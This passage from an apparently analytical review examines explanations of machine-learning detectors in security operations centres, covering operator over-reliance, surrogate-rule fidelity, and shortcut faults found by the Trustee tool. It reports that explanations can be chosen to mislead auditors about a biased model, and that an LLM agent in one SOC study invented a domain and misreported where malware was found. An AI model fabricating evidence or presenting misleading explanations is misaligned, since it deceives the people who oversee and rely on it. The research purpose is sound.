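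The three people who maintained the model were more interested, because finding its mistakes was part of their job. All three wanted a confidence figure, which the tool didn't provide. The researchers had also planned to measure the analysts' trust with a questionnaire, but only one of the eleven filled it in.

A tool that didn't explain a model had a clearer effect on how operators worked. Kersten and colleagues built software that organises an investigation under four headings: whether the rule is relevant to this network, what other alerts are connected, what the internal machine was doing, and what evidence of an attack exists. It fills in simple facts and prepares searches, such as one for how often the same alert has fired before.

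Four junior operators used the tool on 18 alerts, ten of them from staged attacks. The researchers compared them with the five juniors who had worked without it about a year earlier. With the tool, operators looked for connected alerts in all 20 of their investigations of attacks, compared with half of the 44 earlier ones. The median number of steps in these investigations fell from eight to 5.5. Investigating harmless alerts took no fewer steps, and one operator kept looking for evidence after finding enough to dismiss the alert.

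The two groups were made up of different people, and the comparison covers the information they gathered and the steps they took, not how often they were right. Kersten and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which following the same four headings raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. An operator who is normally right 60% of the time would then be right 80% of the time. If the effect holds up, a checklist improves accuracy more than any explanation of a model has yet done in a SOC.

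### Simulated triage and stand-ins

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured accuracy directly. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. With advice from an AI, each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. They saw four alerts with each of four styles of explanation.

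| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Decisions changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| Counterfactual ("what would change the advice") | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% |

These are large differences, but they don't show that explanations improve decisions, because nobody worked without one. Rajhans also doesn't report right and wrong advice separately. If most of the advice was right, a style that simply made people agree more would have raised accuracy, as in the invented example. The study's "trust calibration" score rises from 54 for the confidence display to 78 for the combined style, but it comes from a questionnaire about trust, so it measures how much people trusted the advice, not how well their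 trust matched its quality.

The paper reports that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, which would be over-reliance, but it gives no figures for this and no separate accuracy figures for analysts and students.

The styles also gave people different information about the alert. According to one counterfactual, the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. A reader learns from this that the address is on such a list, which is useful evidence about the event even for someone who ignores the AI's advice. A confidence bar provides no such evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra facts, which a SOC could provide without explaining a model.

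Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how people's reliance on an AI changes over a series of alerts. Their participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were SOC analysts. They worked through clear, borderline and misleading cases with an AI's recommendations. Some accepted the recommendations with less and less scrutiny. Others, after an early mistake by the AI, kept checking and overruling it even after it became accurate. Participants also accepted a recommendation more readily when it was worded definitely.

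All of this is plausible, but the paper provides little support for it. It doesn't report the number of participants or any statistical tests. It also says that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order with the same behaviour from the AI, then compares people who met misleading advice early with people who didn't. That comparison is possible only if "early mistake" means one the participant noticed, in which case the sceptics may have been more careful from the start.

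### Right decisions with wrong reasons

To catch a bad explanation, an operator needs some idea of what a good one would be. Moosmann and colleagues tested whether operators have such an idea, using 12 full-time analysts, junior to senior, at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases from their own workplace, which together contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. For each case, they used their normal tools, including a database of the organisation's machines, to decide whether the alarm was true or false, and wrote down why.

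All the alarms came from the SOC's ordinary detection rules. The researchers gave the analysts no machine-generated explanations and didn't let them use AI. Three reviewers then judged the analysts' written reasons. A reason passed if it showed that the analyst understood why the alarm was true or false, or if it would be useful to a colleague. "This is suspicious" and "everything is normal" did not pass.

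| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, which a special firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated traffic on an unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, already in quarantine | 10 | 4 |

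The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24.

The analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions than at making them. For the correct decisions, the paper counts 22 correct explanations and 35 that were wrong or vague, which gives the headline figure of 39%. Its case-by-case results, shown above, add up to 23 correct explanations, not 22. The analysts also wrote nine explanations for wrong decisions, and none of those were correct. If they are included, about a third of all explanations were correct.

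The gap was clearest for the developers' traffic, which eleven analysts recognised as a false alarm, though only one could say why it was false. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal. When explaining the control server alert, some analysts just repeated its name or copied the SIEM's output. The scheduled scan was easier to explain because one lookup in the database identified the machine as the organisation's own scanner.

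Analysts with more experience or confidence did not tend to write better explanations. One with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while one who rated their own SOC skills as low wrote several good explanations. Another finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without having looked at details such as addresses and domains. The three best performers came from IT support, networking and software development. All three looked at several fields in the logs, compared them with the database and searched for related events. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience, but it gives a SOC no reason to assume that its senior or most confident staff understand their alerts best.

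Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the database. They hadn't found it in the roughly five minutes they had for each case.

The scoring was strict, and some analysts may have understood a case but explained it badly because they didn't routinely write reasons for outsiders. The paper also describes the Windows case inconsistently. Its table lists the case as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm and says the machine should never have produced this traffic. Only two analysts explained this case to the researchers' satisfaction, which is unsurprising if the researchers themselves had trouble describing it consistently.

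The results still make it risky to rely on operators to catch a wrong explanation. Suppose software had told the 11 analysts that the developers' traffic was harmless because it came from a nightly backup. The verdict would have matched their own, and ten of them had no correct reason to compare with the false one. They would have closed the alert correctly, so nobody would have counted an error. But the false reason would have been in the ticket, and a colleague might have used it to write an exception that ignores traffic from that part of the network at night.

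Spotting a wrong explanation is often easier than writing a correct one. An analyst who reads "nightly backup" at three in the afternoon might become suspicious. Moosmann and colleagues didn't test this, so their 39% is not an estimate of how many false explanations operators would catch. It does show that being good at triage doesn't guarantee the knowledge needed to catch them.

The study also weakens one argument for rules. These analysts worked with rule-based alerts every day but often couldn't say what had caused one. In most of these cases, they couldn't explain why the traffic had met the rule's condition, and a readable rule shows only which condition was met.

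### Experiments outside security

The closest test of rule-based explanations comes from medicine. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, simulated a system that helps people with diabetes manage their condition. One group got advice with a rule, which gave the condition that decided the advice and the limit at which the advice would have changed. A second group got advice with an example of a similar earlier situation, and a third got advice alone.

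Rules helped people understand the system a little. People who saw them were better at identifying which factor had decided a particular piece of advice, but did not learn to predict what the system would advise next. Neither rules nor examples led to better decisions than advice alone, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

van der Waa and colleagues suggest a reason. Both styles give details of a single decision but not the cause behind it. Someone who reads that the advice changed because a value was above a limit knows what the system did, but not why the limit is there or whether it makes sense in this case. An extracted rule that stops treating a minute as normal after six failed logins has the same weakness. An operator can identify the deciding condition at once, and still not know whether a seventh failed login matters.

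*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only its result. The formula used either two features or eight. All versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they could see.

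People who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict, which is the kind of understanding readable models are meant to provide. However, they did not follow the formula more closely when it would have helped them. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which it made on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra numbers on the screen may have overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself.

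This is the most troubling result for the claim that operators should trust rules more. The formula people saw was the model itself, so their explanation was accurate and complete, yet they still caught fewer errors. An operator busy comparing 34 failed logins with a limit of 20 may likewise fail to notice that the source is the billing server.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied people's acceptance of wrong advice in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Because their accuracy was similar, people could have improved on the AI's results by overruling it when it was wrong. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added nothing to the improvement from seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence.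 Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

The three studies used different tasks and kinds of explanation, but none found that explanations helped people decide when to rely on the advice. Each found some sign that people became worse at resisting mistaken advice. Zhang and colleagues' small experiment with SHAP charts didn't find a benefit either.

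### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The main reply is that these experiments used explanations that people couldn't easily check. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. They think this accounts for the many disappointing results, and that in most tasks no explanation can make the answer easy to verify.

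In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people across five studies solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong about the exit. Tracing a path through a large maze is tedious, but following a marked route to see whether it goes through a wall is easy. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced it. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept advice blindly when checking takes too much effort.

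Suppose, as before, that a missed attack costs 50 and an investigation costs 1. Software in a SOC advises an operator to close an alert, and such advice is wrong 2% of the time. A check that always reveals a mistake saves 2% of 50, or 1, on average. A full investigation costs just as much, so the operator gains nothing by doing one. If an explanation allows an equally good check at a cost of 0.1, checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.2% of the advice is wrong.

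To improve an operator's decision, an explanation must let them check evidence about whether the alert is an attack. Counting the failed logins confirms only that the rule fired correctly, not that an intruder was responsible. SHAP's weights are even less help, because the operator can confirm the inputs but can't easily recalculate the weights. A better explanation for this alert would be "the password for the billing account expired at 00:00, and all 34 attempts used that account", with links to both records. The operator could check each statement in a few seconds, and together they help show whether this is an attack. Even then, an intruder could be using the same account, so these quick checks may not rule out an attack.

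Banstola and colleagues saw something similar in the university SOC where they tested their software agent. At first the agent reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the web pages it had consulted. The language model could invent a sentence about an address, but separate software took the screenshots, so analysts could see that a result was genuine without repeating the lookup.

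Use of the agent then rose, reaching 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the study. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in their final reports on 90% of the tickets after the change. However, the layout of the reports also changed, among other things, the analysts were gaining experience with the agent, and the three early tickets are too few for a proper comparison. But the researchers observed the shift in attitude as it happened, which fits the idea that people use an explanation when it saves them the work of checking.

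The study covers six experienced analysts and 108 tickets. The analysts usually reused the agent's text, but they agreed with its verdict on only 67% of the tickets. In one case the agent invented a suspicious domain name, and an analyst discovered this by asking where the name came from. In another, the agent found an example of malware in an alert's background notes and reported it as if it were on the user's computer. The researchers take such cases as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant.

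But in nearly all the disagreements, the analysts judged the alert less serious than the agent had. The agent called 30 alerts malicious, and the analysts downgraded eight of them. It called 40 uncertain, and they closed 26 as benign. It called 38 benign, and they agreed every time. Perhaps the agent was right about all 38, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts chose which tickets to give it, but nobody checked the tickets independently. Any attack the agent missed would be among those 38, so the study has no example of an analyst catching a missed attack.

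Local knowledge explains many of the downgrades. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign involved the same tunnelling service, which the analysts knew students on the network commonly use. The agent lacked this knowledge. A screenshot would not have resolved these cases, because it shows only what was on a page. Analysts still have to judge whether the agent looked in the right places and drew the right conclusion.

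### Do the results carry over to operators?

The experiments that counted responses to wrong advice all took place outside security, on tasks such as estimating apartment prices and solving mazes. None of the security studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated them, so anyone applying the findings to a SOC has to judge how operators differ from the people in those experiments.

Operators have some advantages over the participants in the experiments. They can search the logs, ask a colleague or look up a machine's owner, while most participants had only what was on the screen. They also know their network, like the analysts who recognised the students' tunnels. And they are responsible for their decisions, which should make checking more worthwhile, as larger rewards did in the mazes.

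Operators' working conditions, however, make it harder to catch the software's mistakes. An operator may see hundreds of similar alerts and often never learns which decisions were wrong. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made mistakes often enough for people to stay alert. Software that handles mostly harmless alerts might be right for days at a time, which makes it hard to keep looking for mistakes. The analysts at Sandia were professionals whose decisions had real consequences, yet they rarely opened the explanations and nearly always agreed with the model.

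Expertise probably helps when it gives an operator a quick way to check a claim, as with the scheduled scan in Moosmann and colleagues' study. When no quick check exists, operators, like other people, seem likely to take a plausible explanation as a reason to agree. That effect could be much larger or smaller in a SOC, and it may not exist for some alerts.

A trial could settle this. Working operators would handle real alerts with advice, half of them with explanations, and researchers would ensure that some of the advice was wrong, including some that called an attack harmless. The trial would need about 90 pieces of wrong advice with explanations and 90 without to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of wrong advice that operators catch. If one piece in five were wrong, that would mean 900 alerts, or 75 for each of 12 operators. In practice, the trial would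 need somewhat more, because several decisions by one person provide less information than the same number by different people. The workload is realistic, since the five juniors in Kersten and colleagues' first experiment each investigated 80 alerts in a month.

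## How can a readable surrogate mislead the people who trust it?

In the apartment-price experiments, people overlooked a model's mistakes even though they were reading the model's actual formula. A surrogate adds another risk, because its rules may not describe the model that raised the alert.

### If the copy were perfect, why keep the original?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates to explain complex models where mistakes are very costly, as in medicine and criminal justice. The core of the argument has four steps:

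1. If a surrogate matched the model on every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the model.
2. So if there is still a reason to keep the model, the surrogate must disagree with it on some inputs.
3. Someone reading an explanation doesn't know whether the case at hand is one of those inputs.
4. That person therefore can't trust the explanation, or use it as grounds for trusting the model.

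Rudin's example is a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time, so one explanation in ten is wrong.

The claim about perfect copies seems right. Li and colleagues partly accept it, since one of their aims is to run the extracted rules in a firewall without the model. A SOC that does this is using the rules as a new detector and needs to test their accuracy.

The claim that readers can't spot disagreements is weaker. Software can run each event through both the model and the surrogate, and withhold the explanation when they differ. With normality rules, the disagreement is obvious anyway, because an event that matches a rule has no failed condition to display. Operators would sometimes get a score without an explanation, which is less helpful but doesn't mislead them.

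However, comparing outputs catches only different verdicts. Rudin also points out that a surrogate can use completely different features from the model and still reach the same verdict.

Rudin's solution is to build readable models from the start. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped the team correct its data, which improved the predictions significantly. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) reply in *AI/ML for Network Security* that readable models are generally impractical for network traffic because the patterns that matter are too complex.

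More recent work weakens that reply. The detector that Fu and colleagues built learns range conditions from harmless traffic, then uses the same rules to raise alerts and to explain them. On six public datasets, its F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, were at least 98.79%. But one of the datasets needed 15,850 rules, far too many for anyone to review. An event that raises an alert has failed every rule for its server, but the operator sees only the failed conditions of the nearest rule, so the explanation is accurate but leaves a lot out.

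### What an approximation can still do

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) answers that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's calculations. People rely on experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false. Someone who can predict how a system's output would change with its input understands the system in a practical sense, and the paper cites an experiment in which explanations improved this ability.

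They also cite a study in which teams of radiologists and AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the image than with the black-box system alone. The highlighting may have helped by pointing radiologists to evidence they could judge themselves, whether or not it described the model's calculation well.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that approximations keep their value if users stay aware of where and how they depart from the model. Rudin objects that users don't know this. Developers who audit a detector can come closer to knowing it than operators can. If a surrogate's rule contains a suspicious condition, a developer can change the feature it tests in some recorded events, rerun the original model and see whether its output changes. A surrogate that is wrong on 10% of inputs is still useful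 for this, because a false lead wastes only one test.

*UNAD+* uses its surrogate, for example, to look for signs that a classifier depends too heavily on a few features or misses rare attacks. An operator with a few minutes for each alert can't run such tests.

The defence also assumes that whoever provides the explanation wants the reader to find the model's faults. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the provider's and reader's interests conflict. It concludes that providers have many undetectable ways to choose a favourable explanation, and that outsiders would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly. A SOC that buys a detector from a vendor may be partly in this position.

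### 99.89% fidelity from a rule that never fires

The detector in the earlier example raised 1,099 alerts in a million flows. Suppose its surrogate, like the useless decision tree described earlier, never raises an alert, because its only rule is "every flow is normal". The surrogate agrees with the detector on the 998,901 flows that raised no alert, so its fidelity is 99.89%, but it can't explain any of the alerts.

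Overall fidelity is an average of two figures, weighted by how common alerts are:

```
fidelity = a × FA + (1 − a) × FQ

a  = share of events on which the model raises an alert
FA = fidelity on those events
FQ = fidelity on all other events
```

Here a is about 0.0011, so the overall fidelity of a surrogate that matches none of the alerts is only 0.11 percentage points lower than that of one that matches them all. In the worst case, every disagreement falls on an alert. To guarantee that the surrogate matches at least 90% of the 1,099 alerts, a SOC could therefore allow no more than 109 disagreements in the whole million, which means an overall fidelity of at least 99.989%.

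It is simpler to measure FA directly, as the share of the model's alerts that the surrogate also raises. The never-firing rule scores zero. But a surrogate that raises an alert on every flow scores 100%, so a SOC also needs the reverse figure, the share of the surrogate's alerts that the model raised too. Four invented surrogates show how the measures differ:

| Surrogate | Overall fidelity | Model's alerts that it matches | Its own alerts that the model raised too |
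|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 99.89% | 0% | No alerts |
| Fires on every flow | 0.11% | 100% | 0.11% |
| Matches 999 alerts and adds 5,000 | 99.49% | 91% | 17% |
| Matches the 1,000 false alarms but none of the 99 attacks | 99.99% | 91% | 100% |

If the surrogate only explains the model's alerts, the most important measure is the share of those alerts it matches. If it replaces the model, its extra alerts matter too, because operators have to handle them. The surrogate that misses every attack scores very well on all three measures because most of the model's alerts are false alarms. A SOC should therefore test the surrogate separately on confirmed attacks, even if it has only a few.

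Measuring fidelity on alerts only requires comparing the model's decisions with the surrogate's, so nobody needs to know which alerts are real. One day's 1,099 alerts would be enough to estimate a fidelity of 91% to within about two percentage points.

Some researchers already use measures that a surrogate can't pass so easily if it never fires. Jacobs and colleagues calculate an F1 score between the surrogate's decisions and the model's. A rule that never fires scores zero if the calculation treats alerts as the class to detect. Barbado and colleagues would rather leave an event unexplained than explain it wrongly, so they accept a rule only if the model gives the same verdict on every event the rule covers.

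*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) counts as errors only the cases that fit the explanation for a positive decision but get a negative one from the model. On three lending datasets, LIME's explanations had error rates of 3% to 20% by this measure. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) addresses the problem during training by giving the surrogate extra examples of rare, high-scoring events.

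Public test data have a very different mix of events from a working network. Li and colleagues list 288,404 attack records and 687,565 normal ones in CIC-IDS2017, so attacks make up 30% of the dataset. If a detector classified every record correctly, a rule that never fires would agree with it on only 70% of the records.

High fidelity on such data can't come mainly from agreement about quiet traffic, so it is more informative than the same figure from a working network. But fidelity may be lower on a SOC's alerts. Most alerts in these tests come from staged attacks, many of them very unlike normal traffic, whereas most of the 1,099 alerts in the example come from harmless events. Many of these events probably lie close to the detector's boundary, where a surrogate is most likely to disagree with the detector. A SOC can only find out by measuring fidelity on its own alerts.

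### The same verdict for a different reason

Suppose a model raises an alert when a server has many failed logins in a minute. In the recorded traffic, every such minute also had unusually short connections. The surrogate's rule uses connection length instead of failed logins, and it agrees with the model on every recorded event. An operator who reads "connections shorter than 0.2 seconds" may look for a network fault and never check the logins. If an intruder later guesses passwords over one long connection, the model will raise an alert but the surrogate won't.

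Rudin gives the example of a simple model that the news organisation ProPublica built to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The imitation used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce predictions that COMPAS based on age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through these correlations. If so, the surrogate made COMPAS look worse than it was. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates summaries of a model's predictions instead of explanations.

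Jacobs and colleagues tested a published neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of a session to distinguish traffic in a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Their tool, Trustee, extracted a decision tree from the network that makes only three checks, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The tree matched the network's classification on every test case.

The three bytes differed because most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, not because of encryption. The missing header shifted everything after it, so byte 49 held a protocol number in most VPN sessions and part of a hardware address in the others.

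The researchers then changed these three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble those of other traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN session. Instead, its average F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.856 when the researchers altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128. The tree had correctly suggested that the network relied on quirks of the recordings, but the network did not need the particular bytes in the tree. The tree's perfect agreement with the network on the test data therefore did not show how the network reached its decisions.

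The reason a tree gives can also depend on chance. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on another detector, using a different random sample of the data each time. Most of the trees made similar decisions, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. Trustee therefore builds several trees and keeps the one that agrees most with the rest. This avoids unusual trees, but the most typical tree may still give the wrong reason.

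*ReasonX* (2026) includes a similar case with income data. A decision tree and a surrogate for a more complex model both classified the same person correctly, but their rules for the decision used different features. The surrogate's overall fidelity was 92.1%.

### When the explanation looks better than the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value. The model bases its decision on the one people would object to, and the explanation uses the acceptable one. The explanation therefore always matches the model's decision, but a reader may approve a model they would otherwise reject.

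They tested this with law students who were all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. First, 47 students looked at 37 facts about defendants and marked which a model should and shouldn't use. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They produced three explanations of it, each with a fidelity of at least 97%. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

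| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender was enough to make most of the students trust an explanation, and including the facts they wanted seemed to increase their trust further. The students gave similar reasons in their comments. They trusted the most faithful explanation far less than the other two. They had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

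Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between about 10% and either figure is too large to dismiss as chance. The experiment measured what students said about a model, not whether they would follow its advice. The researchers also designed the explanations to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary surrogates mislead people. Nearly all the students who saw the real rules rejected the model, which supports Rudin's case for readable models.

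In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Being able to ask questions may protect people better than a single well-chosen explanation, though six people are too few to be sure.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that software can find such flattering explanations systematically. One of their models predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. They found a list of rules that agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A feature-importance tool ranked gender second for the model and last for the rules. On data about reoffending, they found a list that more than halved the measured racial gap, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of cases.

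They also looked for explanations of single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, they found a rule list that gave the same decision and had no measurable bias among similar people. Each woman would have received a readable, fair-looking reason for a biased model's decision. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can also work for new cases and other models, and concluded that they would be hard to detect in practice.

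The missing 7.2 points of bias in the income example must come from the 9.2% of cases where the rules and the model disagree. Someone with access to both could find it by comparing their decisions for men and women separately, just as a SOC can find a rule that never fires by checking the alerts separately. A reader without access to the model has only the rules and an overall fidelity that looks good.

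A developer can make a similar selection without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose ten extracted rule sets have similar fidelity, and the developer keeps the one a security expert would find most sensible. If the model relies on something that makes no sense, that choice may hide it. Jacobs and colleagues say they want Trustee's rules to largely agree with experts' knowledge, which is an odd requirement for a tool meant to find models that ignore such knowledge. In practice, Trustee chooses trees by how well they match the model and each other, which is safer.

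### A faithful copy of a faulty model

A surrogate can report the model's real reasons and still mislead, because the model may be wrong. Suppose an intruder was already copying files from the billing server every night when the developers recorded their training data. The model learns to treat this traffic as normal, and the surrogate correctly reports the rule that transfers to a certain outside address before 4 a.m. are normal. An operator may mistake this rule for a policy that somebody approved.

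In *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates sometimes matched a neural network closely but predicted real outcomes less accurately than the network did. Some were also less accurate than linear models trained directly on the data. A SOC that wants readable detection rules might do better to learn them from its data than to copy them from a model.

But an operator who reads the rule about the billing server could also ask who owns the outside address, which a low anomaly score would never prompt them to do. Jacobs and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that surrogates can expose such faults.

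Trustee first fits a decision tree to a model's decisions on a sample of the data. It finds events where the tree disagrees with the model, adds them to the sample with the model's decisions, and repeats this, typically 50 times. It then keeps the tree that best matches the model and cuts it down to the branches that handle the most events. An expert looks for signs of a shortcut in the smaller tree and tests the original model to confirm that it uses the shortcut.

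The researchers applied this to published models for networks, most of them for security. One was a random forest that recognised 13 types of attack with near-perfect scores. The attacks included Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The full tree had 899 nodes, too many to understand, but the pruned version identified every Heartbleed attack from the size of the largest packet in the server's replies. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. In the recordings, they found that the attacker had never closed the connection between requests, which made both values unusually high.

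They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each request, and the forest missed all of them. This exposed a serious fault in the forest, but it is also evidence that the tree misrepresented the forest. The new attacks had similar packet sizes to the old ones, so the tree's own test would presumably have caught them. If so, the tree disagreed with the forest on all 1,000 attacks, despite its 99% fidelity on the original data.

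Another model, nPrintML, used the individual bits of each packet and had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. Its tree relied on a field whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In that dataset, attacks came from outside the network and normal traffic from inside, and different attacks were run from different operating systems, so the field's value indicated whether traffic was an attack and which kind. On traffic from a university campus, the model recognised none of the denial-of-service attempts, and its average F1 score fell to 0.282.

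The most relevant case for anomaly scores is Kitsune, a detector made of autoencoders. The researchers tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them to flood other computers. A tree with three branches reproduced Kitsune's scores with a fidelity of 0.94, mainly from the number of packets a device had recently sent. When the researchers spaced out the attack's requests, the scores fell into the range for normal traffic, so an operator would have had no reason to investigate.

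Ordinary accuracy tests had missed these faults because the test data had the same quirks as the training data. The trees gave the researchers something specific to check, and they used their knowledge of network protocols to work out what it meant. They stress that finding a fault proves a model untrustworthy, but a model with no known faults may still be unsound. They could test only models with public code and data, and don't present their results as typical of the field. They leave studies with network operators and security experts for future work.

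Pruning can hide faults that involve rare events. Trustee ranks branches by how many events they handle, and the researchers argue that the smallest branches often reflect chance patterns in the training data. On a working network, though, the branch for a real attack may be one of the smallest. The researchers avoided this problem with Heartbleed by copying the rare attacks until the classes were balanced, but a SOC can't copy attacks it has never recorded.

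### Rules left behind when the network changes

Suppose a developer extracts rules from the billing server's model in March. One rule treats transfers of up to 1,100 megabytes and up to six failed logins as normal. In May the organisation moves to larger invoices, and the developer retrains the model to accept transfers of up to 2,000 megabytes, but nobody extracts the rules again. In June the server moves 1,500 megabytes and has nine failed logins in one night, and the model raises an alert because of the logins. The old rule shows that both limits were exceeded. The operator, who knows that large transfers have been normal for weeks, may close the alert without looking at the logins.

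Traffic can also change while the model stays the same. New software may produce events unlike those the developer used to compare the surrogate with the model, as the new Heartbleed attacks did. Fidelity measured earlier is then a poor guide to how closely the surrogate matches the model on new alerts. A SOC could recalculate fidelity on its alerts every week and extract new rules when it falls, without labeling any events.

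Fu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by updating the model and its rules together. When the rate of operator-confirmed false positives passes a set limit, their software generates examples of harmless traffic from the existing rules, retrains the model on those examples and the false positives, and produces new rules. Starting from one day of harmless traffic, the detector reached an F1 score of 97.55% on a week of attacks. The score rose to 99.65% as the researchers added more days.

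But only false positives trigger the update, so a change that makes the detector miss attacks could go unnoticed. The method also depends on operators not reporting attacks as false alarms, as do the corrections in *Genos*.

*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* updates its surrogate rules as each event arrives. This should keep them closer to the current scores, but a rule's limit might change from six failed logins on Monday to eight on Thursday. Operators who have learned to recognise the rule may not notice the change.

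### Rules that end the investigation too soon

A surrogate can agree with the model, cite a limit that the event really did exceed, and still lead the operator to the wrong decision. Suppose the billing server sends 1,500 megabytes on the last night of the month, and the displayed rule is "more than 1,100 megabytes transferred". The operator remembers that month-end transfers are large and closes the alert. The model's output also depended on a destination that the server had never contacted before, but the surrogate's rule left that feature out. One more search would have revealed the new address. The alert would still pass a fidelity test because the surrogate agreed with the model.

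Nobody has measured how often this happens in a SOC. Besides the over-reliance experiments described earlier, research in other fields gives some reason to expect it. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations, but they cite one study in which empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as real ones, and another in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's cues instead of looking for more information.

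Rules can raise trust too. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used software that searches for good settings in an optimisation task. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9 when they saw rule-based explanations, an increase of less than half a standard deviation. Visual and written explanations also raised trust significantly, but on fewer of the questionnaire's subscales. The questionnaire didn't measure whether the extra trust was justified.

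*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured that more directly, using answers from language models. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. People judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was highest with explanations that argued only for the answer, and lowest with those that gave reasons both for and against it.

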